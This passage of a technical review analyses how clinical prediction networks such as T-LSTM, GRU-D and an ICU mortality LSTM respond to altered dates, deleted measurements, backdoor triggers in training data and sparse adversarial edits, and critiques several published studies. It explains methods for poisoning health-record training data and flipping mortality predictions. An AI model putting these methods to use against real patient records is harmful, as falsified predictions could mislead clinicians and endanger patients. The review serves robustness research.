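The real data came from 654 people in a long-running study of Parkinson's disease, with gaps of 1 to 26 months between records. T-LSTM predicted 82 measures of the disease with a mean squared error of 0.57, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary LSTM and 0.59 for the forget-gate variant. It also sorted the participants into two groups that differed significantly on five clinical features, while the variant's groups differed on three, although nobody knows the correct grouping.

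Neither experiment includes a wrong date or an attack. Deleting random elements lengthens the gaps, but T-LSTM still received the true elapsed times. The results show that the network can use correct timing, but they don't show how it responds when the timing is wrong.

### What one wrong date does to the memory

The equations give part of the answer. What follows is a derivation with invented memory values, not an experimental finding. Substituting the second line into the third shows that changing a gap from $\Delta$ to $\Delta'$ changes the adjusted memory by exactly

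$$\big(g(\Delta')-g(\Delta)\big)\,C^S .$$

Take a single memory entry with $C=0.8$ and $C^S=0.5$, which leaves $C^T=0.3$:

| Recorded gap (days) | $g$ | Adjusted memory $C^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.761 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.440 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.287 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 0.175 | 0.39 |
| 3,000 | 0.125 | 0.36 |

Changing the gap from 30 to 300 days lowers $C^*$ by only 0.056, from about 0.44 to 0.39. Whatever date the attacker enters, $C^*$ stays between 0.3 and 0.8, because $g$ lies between 0 and 1. In general, tanh keeps $C^S$ between −1 and 1, so altering one gap moves each memory entry by less than 1. Measurements enter the network without such a direct limit, though the gates and tanh also restrict their effect.

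Shortening a gap changes $C^*$ more than lengthening it. Cutting the gap from 30 days to 1 raises $C^*$ by 0.24, more than four times the effect of adding 270 days. This is because $g$ is steeper at short gaps, and a one-day error near a gap of zero changes it almost 150 times as much as one near 30 days. A record with closely spaced visits is therefore more sensitive to small date changes than one with visits months apart.

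The limit depends on the logarithmic form of $g$. If $g$ were $1/\Delta$ instead, a gap of 0.1 units would give $g=10$ and raise $C^*$ to 5.3, so the network would amplify the short-term memory instead of discounting it. Two records with the same timestamp would cause a division by zero. A developer can prevent both problems by setting a minimum gap.

An attacker edits dates, though, and most dates affect two gaps. If a patient has visits on days 0, 30 and 60, and the attacker moves the middle visit to day 59, the gap before it grows to 59 days and the gap after it shrinks to 1. The share of short-term memory that survives the first gap falls from 29% to 24%, while the share that survives the second rises from 29% to 76%. To lengthen only one gap, the attacker has to change the first or last date in the record, or shift every visit after the gap.

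Later steps can enlarge the effect. At the visit where the gap changes, the gates depend only on the current codes and the previous hidden state, so they stay the same. With a forget gate of 0.9, the change of 0.056 becomes 0.050 in the new memory. At the next visit, T-LSTM splits that memory again, and the altered hidden state also enters all three gates. For a memory with a single entry, the split followed by the forget gate multiplies a small change by

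$$f\,\big[1-(1-g)\,W_d\,(1-(C^S)^2)\big].$$

If $W_d=-4$, $g=0.287$, $f=0.9$ and $C^S$ is close to zero, the factor is about 3.5, and a change of 0.050 grows to 0.17. If $W_d=1$ and the other values are unchanged, the factor is about 0.26, and the same change shrinks to about 0.013. Growth is limited because tanh keeps every entry of the hidden state between −1 and 1. The final score can therefore change by at most twice the sum of the absolute output weights, but this bound is usually far too loose to rule out a flipped prediction. Baytas and colleagues did not measure whether the weights of trained T-LSTMs enlarge or damp date changes.

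### When a changed date should change the prediction

A prediction that changes with the date can be correct. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Myopia Prediction for Adolescents via Time-Aware Deep Learning*, trained a T-LSTM on the eye tests of 37,586 young people in Chengdu, modifying it so that each step receives the time until the next record. To forecast a child's eyesight on a different future date, the user changes only the last interval, so the model must respond to that interval to be useful.

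This makes it hard to say what an adversarial example is when the input is a date, as it is with a large rise in lactate. Ten months between two heart failure admissions suggests a more stable patient than one month, so a model that lowers its estimate when one month is changed to ten may be working correctly on a false record. A fairer test would shift dates by amounts that doctors would regard as unimportant, perhaps a day or two for visits that are months apart. By the arithmetic above, such shifts have very little direct effect on T-LSTM. Visits close together are more interesting to test, because a day matters more to the model and may also matter more to the doctor.

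### DeepCare, ATTAIN and GRU-D

*DeepCare* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2017) applies the same logarithmic discount to the forget gate, so the discount acts on the whole memory instead of one part. In the example above, lengthening the gap from 30 to 300 days would change the new memory by 0.080, compared with 0.050 in T-LSTM.

They also describe a more flexible version, in which the forget gate receives three numbers computed from the gap: $\Delta/60$, $(\Delta/180)^2$ and $(\Delta/365)^3$. At 30 days these are 0.5, 0.03 and 0.0006. At 3,000 days, which a wrong year could easily produce, they are 50, 278 and 555. Unless the learned weights are tiny, such large numbers push the gate almost fully open or shut, so the network keeps or erases nearly all of its memory.

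Dates also affect DeepCare's output when the network averages its hidden states over the past 12 months, the past 24 months and the full history, with more weight on recent visits. Moving a visit from just inside the 12-month limit to just outside it removes that visit from one of the three averages. A change of a few days can therefore have an abrupt effect, which cannot happen with T-LSTM's smooth discount.

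*ATTAIN* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) combines elapsed time with attention, meaning learned weights for how much each past event matters now. While T-LSTM carries forward only the latest memory, ATTAIN adds up several earlier ones, each multiplied by its attention weight and by a discount for the time since that event. One wrong date can therefore alter an event's weight at many later steps, as well as changing the gaps on either side of it. In predicting septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection, ATTAIN reached an AUC of 0.811, against 0.745 for T-LSTM and 0.716 for an ordinary LSTM. Zhang and colleagues did not test it with altered times.

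These gains suggest that timing is useful, but they don't measure how far a prediction moves when a date is wrong. In the 2020 comparison by Sun, Hong and colleagues, T-LSTM's AUC for predicting death in MIMIC-III was 0.817, barely above an ordinary LSTM's 0.812. Dates may still affect T-LSTM's predictions a good deal, since AUC doesn't measure sensitivity to edits, as the lactate example showed.

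GRU-D, the model that Che and colleagues designed, works on time series with missing values. For each measurement $d$ it receives the mask entry $m_t^d$ (1 for a recorded value, 0 for a missing one) and the time $\delta_t^d$ since the last recorded value. It turns these times into decay rates,

$$\gamma_t=\exp\{-\max(0,\;W_\gamma\delta_t+b_\gamma)\},$$

and fills a missing value with a mixture of the last recorded value and the average over all training patients:

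$$\hat x_t^d=m_t^d x_t^d+(1-m_t^d)\big(\gamma_t^d\,x_{\text{last}}^d+(1-\gamma_t^d)\,\bar x^d\big).$$

GRU-D also applies a decay to the hidden state and feeds the mask directly into its gates.

Suppose an attacker deletes the lactate of 3.4 at hour 48 in the sample record from the first section. The last recorded value is 1.9. If the average is 2.0 and $\gamma$ is 0.8, GRU-D fills the cell with 1.92, which replaces a worrying result with an ordinary one. The deletion also changes the mask entry from 1 to 0. A deletion earlier in the stay would also lengthen $\delta$ at every hour until the next lactate test, which would further affect the hidden state.

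Adding a false measurement is less conspicuous than deleting a real one. If the attacker inserts a measurement equal to the value the software would have filled in, the value for that hour stays the same and only the mask, which marks the values as measured or missing, changes. A robustness test that perturbs values but keeps the mask fixed would not cover this edit.

Che and colleagues examined one way masks can mislead a model. Using recordings of hand gestures, they created four data sets that varied in how closely missing values were related to the right answer. A simpler network, which received the mask and the elapsed times as extra inputs, did badly when the relation was weak, while GRU-D performed well on all four. On deaths in MIMIC-III, GRU-D had an AUC of 0.853, against 0.838 for the simpler network and 0.825 for one that filled gaps with averages. These results are good evidence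 that GRU-D doesn't learn a relation that is absent from its training data, but they don't test whether an attacker could exploit a relation that is present.

### How an attack on dates could work

Gradients make such an attack straightforward to set up. In T-LSTM, backpropagation gives the effect of each gap on the final score $z$:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \Delta_t}=g'(\Delta_t)\sum_k \frac{\partial z}{\partial C^*_{t-1,k}}\,C^S_{t-1,k}.$$

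If $s_t$ is the date of visit $t$, moving it later lengthens the gap before it and shortens the gap after it, so

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_t}=\frac{\partial z}{\partial \Delta_t}-\frac{\partial z}{\partial \Delta_{t+1}}.$$

An attacker could compute this for every visit and shift the dates with the largest values. The formula holds only while the visits stay in the same order. If one visit moves past another, the network receives their codes in a different order, and the score can jump in a way the gradient does not predict.

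The closest work found in the search, *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes* (2025), deals with this difficulty in another family of models, which predict sequences of events in continuous time. It reports that these models are vulnerable to attack, and notes that even a small shift in time can change the order of events. Researchers have also attacked HiTANet, a time-aware network for medical records, by changing the diagnosis codes it takes as input.

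### Backdoors

In the attacks described so far, the attacker looks for a change that fools a trained model. A backdoor attack begins before training. The attacker plants altered records in the training data, each with a false label and the same pattern, called a trigger. The model learns to associate the trigger with the label the attacker wants. Later, the attacker adds the trigger to a patient's record to get that prediction.

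| | Attack at prediction time | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training | Before training, and again at prediction time |
| What the attacker needs | Gradients or the model's outputs | Control over some training records and their labels |
| The change to a record | Usually computed for that record | The same trigger for every record |
| What a success shows | The model is fragile on that record | The model has learned a planted association |

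A successful backdoor is therefore not evidence that a model trained on clean data is fragile. But because a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, good accuracy on ordinary patients does not rule out a backdoor.

In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) reported what was, to their knowledge, the first backdoor attack on electronic health records. They attacked logistic regression, a non-recurrent neural network and an LSTM on the mortality prediction task of Harutyunyan and colleagues, which uses 17 measurements over 48 hours. The attacker needed no knowledge of the models.

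Joe and colleagues' trigger is a set of small curves, one for each measurement, which the attacker adds to the recorded values. Random noise would reveal the attack, because a patient's height would change from hour to hour. They therefore estimated how each measurement varies over time in real patients and drew the curves from that pattern. The curve for height is nearly flat, and the one for blood pressure varies more. They left missing values missing and did not change the timestamps.

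With less than 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on average across the three models, counting only test records that carried the trigger and whose true label differed from the attacker's target. Performance on clean records stayed about the same. The LSTM was the most resistant, but a stronger trigger and more poisoned data raised the success rate to 100% there too. Joe and colleagues suspect that only the last hours of the trigger have much effect on the LSTM, and cite Sun and colleagues on the importance of late measurements, but they did not test this explanation.

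The attack by Joe and colleagues (2022) uses the missingness mask as the trigger. The attacker picks one pattern of present and missing values for the whole 48-hour grid and imposes it on each poisoned record. To match the pattern, the attacker deletes measurements where it has gaps and uses the usual filling rule to supply values that it requires but the record lacks. A random pattern would look odd, so Joe and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that can generate new examples resembling its training data, to produce realistic patterns.

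The experiments covered linear regression, a network without recurrence, an LSTM and a GRU. Poisoning 2% of the training data cut the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 0.45 on records with the trigger. All four models then scored below 0.115, the level of random guessing. On clean records, the area fell by only about 0.01 on average, and the calibration curves barely changed.

The mask is also easier for a model to learn than the added curves. Linear regression reached a 98% attack success rate with 0.4% of the data poisoned, whereas the 2021 trigger needed 3%. In a training set of 15,000 stays, that is 60 records instead of 450. Joe and colleagues could also limit the attack to patients who weighed more than 80 kg. To do this, they also planted the trigger in lighter patients' records, but with the correct labels, so that the models learned to respond to it only in heavier patients.

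However, the change to each record is considerable. The grid has 816 cells, and about 57% are normally empty. A random pattern with the same share of gaps would differ from the patient's real one in roughly half the cells (2 × 0.57 × 0.43 ≈ 0.49). The generated patterns are closer to real ones, but the attacker still has to delete real measurements and insert invented ones throughout the stay. Joe and colleagues used the similarity between masks to judge how well the trigger was hidden, and they report no trial in which people inspected the records.

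They also acknowledge that the attack may be weaker against models that do not take the mask as an input. However, leaving out the mask would make GRU-D and similar networks less accurate.

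## How was the first attack on a clinical LSTM built, and what did it find?

Sun and colleagues used optimization to search for an altered record that the LSTM would put in the opposite class, while keeping the total change small. For more than half of the patients whom the network had correctly labelled as survivors, the attack changed the prediction to death without moving any value by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. It altered about 3% of the record on average. Most of the altered values were probably ones that nobody had measured, which affects how worrying the result is.

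The attack could change only the values in the grid, because this LSTM, unlike T-LSTM and GRU-D, received neither elapsed times nor a missingness mask.

### The records and the network

The data were 37,559 series from MIMIC-III, of which 4,153 ended in death. Sun and colleagues prepared the series in four steps:

1. They filled the gaps with each patient's averages.
2. They removed outliers. For each measurement they computed the interquartile range (IQR), which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and discarded any value more than 1.5 IQRs outside those percentiles. The patient's previous value took its place.
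3. They fitted every series into 48 hours by cutting the early hours of long series and putting a filler value in front of short ones.
4. They rescaled each measurement so that its lowest value in the data became 0 and its highest became 1.

The median series was only 32 hours long, so in about half of the records the first 16 hours contain only filler. Since every series ends at its last recorded hour, the network may have received data from shortly before a patient's death. Sun and colleagues describe no gap between the last measurement and the outcome, so some of the LSTM's high AUC of 0.909 may come from patients whose measurements already showed they were dying. Wang, McDermott and colleagues (2019) include a gap in the prediction tasks of *MIMIC-Extract*, a public tool for preparing this database, so that the inputs don't give the answer away. The model in *Updating mortality risk estimation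 in intensive care units* also leaves a gap, using 36 hours of data to predict death after a further 12 hours.

The network is small, with an LSTM layer of 128 units, an ordinary layer of 32, and an output layer of two, one for each label. Sun and colleagues trained and tested it by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

The training set had equal numbers of deaths and survivors, because most survivors were left out, but the test set kept the original mix. Balancing the training data moves the decision boundary. If a network is well calibrated on balanced data, it predicts a 50% risk of death for a patient whose actual risk equals the death rate in the full data, here 11.1%. A prediction of "deceased" from this network therefore means roughly "at higher risk than the average patient", which helps to explain why its precision was only 0.41.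 An attack can also flip a survivor's label without making the patient look likely to die.

### The objective, term by term

The output layer computes two scores, called logits, one for survival and one for death. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities. Write $Z_s$ for the logit of the label the network currently gives and $Z_a$ for the logit of the label the attacker wants. The attack looks for the record $\tilde X$ that solves

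$$\min_{\tilde X}\;\max\{Z_s(\tilde X)-Z_a(\tilde X),\,-\kappa\}+\lambda\,\|\tilde X-X\|_1 .$$

The first term is the current label's logit minus the logit of the label the attacker wants. If the logits are 1.2 for survival and −0.3 for death, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance of survival is about 82%. The attack reduces this difference, and the label flips once it falls below 0. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far below 0 the attack should push it. Sun and colleagues note that attackers usually set $\kappa$ to 0 to get smaller changes, so the attack isn't rewarded for making the wrong prediction confident.

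Logits have a practical advantage over probabilities because the lead does not flatten out as the predicted probability approaches 100%. At 99.9%, a small change in the lead barely changes the probability (the slope is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001), so the probability's gradient gives the attack little guidance.

The second term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every unit of change, in whichever cell it occurs, which makes the changes sparse. Suppose the lead is 0.5 and depends on three entries with weights 5, 3 and 1. Removing the lead with the smallest $L_1$ penalty means changing the first entry by 0.1 and leaving the others alone. A penalty on squared changes would instead spread the changes over all three entries, at about 0.071, 0.043 and 0.014.

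Sun and colleagues preferred sparse changes because they wanted to locate vulnerable measurements, and an attack that alters every measurement can't show which ones are vulnerable. They also worried that many simultaneous changes could make a record describe a different illness. They gave the example of an attack that adds both hypertension and heart failure to the record of a patient who never had either.

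Changing one value alone can also produce a physiologically impossible set of measurements, which weakens the second reason. Three of the 19 measurements are blood pH, bicarbonate and the partial pressure of carbon dioxide in arterial blood (PaCO2), which are chemically related: pH ≈ 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × PaCO2)). With a bicarbonate of 24 mmol/L, raising PaCO2 from 40 to 48 mmHg should lower the pH from 7.40 to 7.32. Nothing in the objective prevents a sparse attack from raising PaCO2 and leaving the pH at 7.40.

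The method comes from image research. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) used it to make a classifier label a photograph of an ostrich as a safe, a shoe shop or a vacuum cleaner. Jinfeng Yi co-authored both *EAD* and the clinical study by Sun and colleagues. *EAD* penalizes the $L_1$ size and the squared $L_2$ size of the change, and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues dropped the squared $L_2$ term, and their published objective does not limit the values. Both attacks are white-box, and *MedAttacker* (2021) presents a black-box alternative.

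### How soft thresholding finds the changes

The $L_1$ penalty has a kink at zero, where an ordinary gradient step doesn't work well. The usual remedy is iterative soft thresholding, which alternates between a gradient step and a shrinking step:

1. Start from the original record, $\tilde X^{(0)}=X$.
2. Compute the gradient of the first term, $J$, by backpropagation through the 48 hours, and take a step of size $\alpha$ against it.
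3. Measure how far each entry now lies from its original value, $d=\tilde X^{(k)}-\alpha\nabla J(\tilde X^{(k)})-X$.
4. Pull each entry back towards its original value by $\lambda$, and restore the original if the entry was within $\lambda$ of it:

$$\tilde X^{(k+1)}=X+\operatorname{sign}(d)\odot\max(|d|-\lambda,\,0).$$

5. Run the network on the new record. Stop if the label has flipped, and otherwise go back to step 2.

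Chen and colleagues also cut off any result below 0 or above 1 in step 4. (In the textbook method the threshold is $\alpha\lambda$. Both papers use the penalty itself, which with a fixed step size only changes the scale of $\lambda$.)

The formula that Sun and colleagues print for the shrinking step is different: $S_\lambda(a)=\max(a-\lambda,0)$. It lacks the sign, and it shrinks the value itself instead of its distance from the original. With $\lambda=0.02$ and three invented entries, the two versions give:

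| Entry | Original | After gradient step | Standard update | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Temperature | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| PaCO2 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

As printed, the formula would pull all 912 entries towards zero at every step, including those that don't need to change for the attack to work. This is almost certainly a notation error, because Sun and colleagues describe shrinking the deviation from the original record, and their altered records contain both increases and decreases, with most entries unchanged. A reimplementation should use the standard update.

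The update also determines which entries the attack changes. Each entry starts at its original value, and the shrinking step returns it there if its first gradient step is smaller than $\lambda$. After that, it can change only if its gradient grows as other entries change. An entry with a strong gradient moves a little further with each update, so a higher $\lambda$ produces fewer but larger changes.

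### Choosing a record and scoring the measurements

Sun and colleagues ran the attack on each patient with a range of values for $\lambda$, which gave several altered records to choose from. To choose among them they defined a perturbation distance score,

$$D=\sqrt{\mathrm{MAP}^2+\beta\,\mathrm{PP}^2},$$

where MAP is the largest single change and PP is the share of entries changed. They set $\beta=2$ because they cared more about sparsity. Take a record in which the largest change is 0.15 and 3% of the entries differ from the original, which is about 27 of the 912. Its score is $\sqrt{0.15^2+2\times0.03^2}\approx 0.156$.

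Altering 3% of the entries adds only 0.006 to the score, so the choice of $\beta$ doesn't have its intended effect, at least for changes of this size. A record with a largest change of 0.10 and 8% of its entries altered scores 0.151, and the rule would select it even though it has 73 altered entries instead of 27.

The susceptibility score is meant to show which measurements are vulnerable across all patients. For measurement $j$ at hour $i$, it multiplies the largest change in any patient by the share of patients in whom the attack changed that cell:

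$$S_{ij}=\max_k|\Delta X_{ijk}|\times\frac{\text{number of patients with a change at }(i,j)}{n}.$$

Adding up the 48 hourly scores gives one total per measurement. Sun and colleagues describe each hourly score as an expected maximum change, though it isn't an expectation in the usual sense. It multiplies the largest change by the share of patients changed, so one unusual patient can dominate it. Suppose the attack changes a cell in 100 of 1,000 patients, by 0.02 in 99 of them and by 0.60 in the last. The score is 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06. Without that last patient it would be about 0.002.

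A more basic problem with using the maximum is that the score counts a larger maximum change as greater susceptibility. Small changes are enough to fool a susceptible network, so a large change is a sign that the network was hard to fool. Sun and colleagues themselves interpret large values in the map of maximum changes as indicating a classifier that is certain of its predictions.

### What the attack found

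With no change above 0.15, the attack switched the model's prediction to "deceased" for more than half of the survivors it had classified correctly. This took changes to 3% of entries on average, so individual patients may have needed more. Sun and colleagues also report an average change of less than 0.02, presumably over the altered entries.

Changing a patient's predicted outcome from "deceased" to "alive" was harder than the reverse, yet the susceptibility scores were higher in this direction. Summed over all 19 measurements, they came to about 9.1, compared with about 5.0 for the easier direction. The score rises with the size of the change required, so the harder direction would be expected to score higher. The score can therefore at best compare measurements within one direction of attack.

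| Rank | Alive to deceased | Deceased to alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium (0.64) | Creatinine (1.95) |
| 2 | PaCO2 (0.61) | Sodium (1.48) |
| 3 | Bicarbonate (0.57) | Lactate (0.72) |
| 4 | Glucose (0.51) | Bicarbonate (0.56) |
| 5 | Creatinine (0.46) | pH (0.54) |

Sodium and creatinine rank near the top in both directions, while PaCO2 drops to ninth in the second. The order within the first column is uncertain because the scores' published margins of 0.12 to 0.15 overlap. Lactate's ranking is the strangest, at third when the attack makes dying patients look safe but sixteenth of 19 when it makes survivors look ill.

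In both directions the attack mostly changed recent hours, although breathing rate, oxygen saturation and sodium tended to be more susceptible at earlier hours. The objective doesn't depend on time, so this pattern must come from the network and the data. The forget gate is one likely reason, because it weakens the influence of early hours. The filler is another, because if the network skips the filled hours, as a masking value is normally meant to ensure, changing them has no effect. The last hours may also carry the most information about who is dying. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

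A second group, Wang, Tang and colleagues, has since repeated the attack in *RADAR*, a paper mainly about detecting altered records. They reused the processed data and the LSTM design. With the $L_1$ attack, the largest change in a successfully altered record was 0.138, evidently as an average, which fits the original result well. The total change was 0.815, compared with 3.672 without any penalty on distance, so the $L_1$ term makes the total change much smaller.

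The *RADAR* experiments also found that the attacks changed recent hours most, and that predictions of death were harder to flip than predictions of survival. Wang and colleagues suggest the difference arises because a classifier trained on data with few deaths is very confident when it does predict death. That explanation does not fit the original network, which was trained on balanced data. Its low decision boundary is a more natural explanation, since a survivor only has to look sicker than average to be classified as a death.

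But this is a partial replication. The records come from the same hospital and were prepared the same way, so any oddities in the preparation carry over. The later paper also has 33,521 series instead of 37,559, and its LSTM reached an AUC of only 0.812, with no explanation for the gap. The replication still suggests that the vulnerability isn't peculiar to one trained network.

The same paper shows that the first attack didn't find the smallest possible changes. Adding a term that rewards closeness to the original record under a bell-shaped distribution reduced the total change from 0.815 to 0.524. This term depends only on the straight-line distance between the original and altered records, so it works much like the squared penalty that Sun and colleagues had removed, although the paper presents it as a way to make altered records more realistic.

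Neither group attacked a simpler model such as logistic regression for comparison. Without that, it's hard to say how much of the fragility is due to the LSTM, because any classifier has some patients close to its threshold.

### What a change of 0.15 means for a patient

Sun and colleagues don't publish the minimum and maximum of each measurement, so readers can't convert their results exactly into clinical units, but they can make a reasonable estimate because the study's outlier rule limits the range.

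*Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Intensive Care Unit Patients Using Causal SurvivalNet* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives heart rate quartiles of 75 and 101 beats per minute in MIMIC-IV. The IQR is 26, so the rule keeps values from 75 − 39 = 36 to 101 + 39 = 140. A change of 0.15 is 15% of that 104-beat range, or about 16 beats per minute. For creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, the quartiles are 0.7 and 1.4 mg/dL and the upper limit is 2.45 mg/dL.

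The *MIMIC-Extract* paper gives a mean of 138.6 mmol/L and a standard deviation of 5.3 mmol/L for sodium, and a mean of 41.2 mmHg and a standard deviation of 9.6 mmHg for PaCO2. If the values are normally distributed, the rule keeps a range about 5.4 standard deviations wide, and 0.15 of that range is about 0.8 of a standard deviation.

| Measurement | Estimated range | Change of 0.15 | Change of 0.02 | Hours with a real value |
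|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats/min) | 36 to 140 | 16 | 2 | 90% |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 0 to 2.45 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 8.9% |
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 124 to 153 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 10% |
| PaCO2 (mmHg) | 15 to 67 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 8.2% |

These figures are rough, partly because the heart rate and creatinine quartiles come from admission values in a later version of the database. Sun and colleagues also computed their limits after filling gaps with averages, which vary less than single measurements, so the true ranges for laboratory values may be narrower and the changes smaller.

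Even so, a change of 0.15 is not negligible. Doctors can diagnose acute kidney injury from a rise in creatinine of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. A fall in sodium from 137 to 133 takes a patient from normal to mildly low, and a rise in PaCO2 from 41 to 49 suggests a breathing problem. But hardly any doctor would care about the typical change of under 0.02, such as 0.6 mmol/L of sodium. So the successful attacks seem to combine a few changes that could be clinically relevant with a larger number that are not, and the published figures don't show how much each kind contributed to the flipped prediction.

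The creatinine estimate also exposes a problem with the data. Patients with kidney failure often have values of 4 mg/dL or more. With a limit near 2.45, the outlier rule would treat these values as errors and replace them, so the network may have learned from records that were missing some of the most alarming results.

### Changing values that nobody measured

The last column of the table matters more for interpretation than the clinical units. In the *MIMIC-Extract* data, only about one sodium cell in ten contains a real measurement, and the share is 2.8% for lactate and 1.3% for albumin. The top five measurements in each direction are all laboratory values. If the attack picked laboratory cells regardless of whether they contained real measurements, only two or three of the 27 altered cells would hold an actual test result.

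No laboratory error could produce such a record. Suppose a patient has five sodium tests in 48 hours and the laboratory reports one of them 5 mmol/L too high. The patient's average rises by 1 mmol/L, and the software writes that average into all 43 empty cells. The single error changes 44 of the 48 sodium values, one by about 0.17 on the rescaled range and the others by about 0.035 each. The change is not sparse, and its total of around 1.7 is twice that of the average attack in the *RADAR* experiments.

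The mistake wouldn't necessarily flip the prediction, because all 44 values move in the same direction and the network may respond to some hours in the opposite way from others. Sun and colleagues compared two sample patients and found that higher sodium pushed the prediction towards "alive" around hours 38 to 44, but towards "deceased" at hour 48. They suggest that doctors could use such patterns to interpret fluctuations.

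Alternatively, the network may have learned, sensibly, that a late rise in sodium is a bad sign. Or it may resemble model B in the earlier lactate example, whose weakness an attacker could exploit only after the software had filled in missing values. To tell these two explanations apart, one could restrict the attack to measured values and rerun the filling step after each change. Sun and colleagues didn't do this, and they say they placed no strict constraints on the attacks.

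### A flaw or a decisive sign?

Sun and colleagues call a measurement susceptible if changing it easily changes the prediction, but important measurements also fit this definition. In the example with weights of 5, 3 and 1, the sparse attack changed the entry with weight 5. For any linear model, the attack with the smallest $L_1$ norm changes the entries with the largest weights, so the susceptibility ranking is a ranking by importance. An LSTM is not linear, but the same reasoning applies near each record.

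Sodium is a good example because there is evidence that it deserves attention. In the 2025 study, Wang, Li and colleagues found a nonlinear relation between sodium and in-hospital death. *Admission serum sodium and potassium levels predict survival among critically ill patients* links sodium to survival in patients with acute kidney injury, also using MIMIC-III. A mortality model that ignored sodium would be harder to attack through sodium, but it would probably predict mortality less accurately.

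The direction of the effect is suspicious for creatinine. Sun and colleagues found that raising PaCO2 and lowering creatinine and sodium pushed the prediction towards death in their sample survivor, and that the directions reversed in the patient who died. They call this consistent with intuition, which is true for PaCO2, but low creatinine usually means that the kidneys are working. In *Dynamic prognostic prediction in sepsis using longitudinal blood gas trajectories*, the patients who died had higher creatinine than those who survived. The network may have learned a real pattern, since creatinine comes from muscle and very ill patients lose muscle. The removal of high values as outliers could also have distorted what it learned. Two patients are too few to tell, but a result like this should make a developer look more closely.

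The size of a change in predicted risk matters as well as its direction. Lowering sodium from 137 to 133 might raise the predicted risk of death from 8% to 13%. That reaction is right if death rates really differ that much between otherwise similar patients with those two values, but if the rates hardly differ, the network is fragile in a way that should worry a hospital. The susceptibility score can't distinguish these cases because it contains no information about real outcomes at the altered values.

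Low scores are just as ambiguous. Sun and colleagues suggest that doctors can regard measurements with low scores as more robust to attack. Temperature has one of the lowest scores in both directions, which could mean that the network uses it in a stable way or barely uses it. If the network barely uses temperature, its prediction might not change even when a patient has a dangerous fever.

### Using the scores to guide repeat testing

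Sun and colleagues propose using their scores to decide which laboratory tests to repeat, and how often. A doctor would run the mortality model at admission, then order more tests for measurements with high scores and fewer for those with low scores. This could save money without making the predictions less accurate.

This idea has some merit because most laboratory cells are filled in, so a high score often means that the prediction depends on a guess, and a new test would replace the guess with a measurement. But how useful a test is also depends on how uncertain the current value is and whether the result could change the treatment, and the score includes neither. A sodium level that has been stable for two days may not need checking again, however sensitive the network is to it.

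Cutting back on tests with low scores is the riskier half of the proposal. Lactate ranks near the bottom when the attack makes survivors look ill, so a hospital that followed this ranking would measure it less often in patients predicted to survive. Yet rising lactate can be an early warning that such a patient is deteriorating. The ranking reflects how sensitive the network is to a test, not the test's medical value. Fewer tests would also mean more filled-in values than the network had in training, which alone might reduce its accuracy.

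The scores are also hard to use at admission, because they refer to hours counted back from the end of a series, and nobody knows yet when the series will end.

The researchers could have run a simple check by deleting low-scoring tests from the stored records, filling the gaps again and measuring how much the AUC fell, but they report no such experiment. Their aim was to reduce wasteful testing. Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments*, describe overuse of tests as a substantial source of unnecessary cost and address it more directly, with models that predict which tests a patient will get. A weakness of such models is that they learn from what doctors order now, including unnecessary tests.

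Later work also uses attacks to guide monitoring, but looks for patterns over time instead of single cells. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records via Adversarial Attack*, introduced TSAttack, which exploits the temporal structure of a record. They use the altered records to identify susceptible temporal patterns in each patient's data, and report better performance in adversarial settings on MIMIC-III. Patterns are more natural for doctors, who watch for a creatinine level that climbs over several hours more than for its value at hour 46. But a climb that flips the prediction may be something the model should detect, so a hospital would still need outcome data to tell whether the pattern shows a flaw in the model or a real warning sign in the patient.

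## Can records made of diagnosis codes be attacked too?

Yes, they can. *MedAttacker* replaced at most five diagnosis codes per patient and flipped the predictions of three networks for 3% to 27% of test patients, depending on the network and the disease. Random replacements flipped predictions for fewer than 2%. One of the three networks was RETAIN, the recurrent model whose builders had edited one patient's record by hand. Sun and colleagues' method for measurements can't be applied directly to codes, because an attacker can't change a code by a small amount such as 0.02, and the altered history still has to make medical sense.

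### Why codes need a different search

Because the smallest possible change is a whole code, gradients can mislead an attacker: they describe the effect of tiny changes, while a code's entry has to jump from 0 to 1. Suppose two codes are absent from a record and the score depends on them as

$$z = 2\tanh(3x_1) + 3x_2.$$

At zero the gradient is 6 for the first code and 3 for the second, so a gradient attack would add the first. But adding the first code raises the score by only 1.99, while adding the second raises it by 3.

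Codes also interact. Suppose a patient has a heart failure code in two visits, and the network predicts a high risk if either is present. Removing only one does not change the prediction, so an attacker who tests codes one at a time would dismiss both, even though removing both flips the prediction.

Trying every combination of code substitutions is impractical. In the heart failure data used for MedAttacker, a visit has 4.24 codes on average, so 20 visits contain about 85. With ten possible substitutes for each code, there are about 3.3 trillion ways to replace exactly five of them. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, classify the general problem as NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

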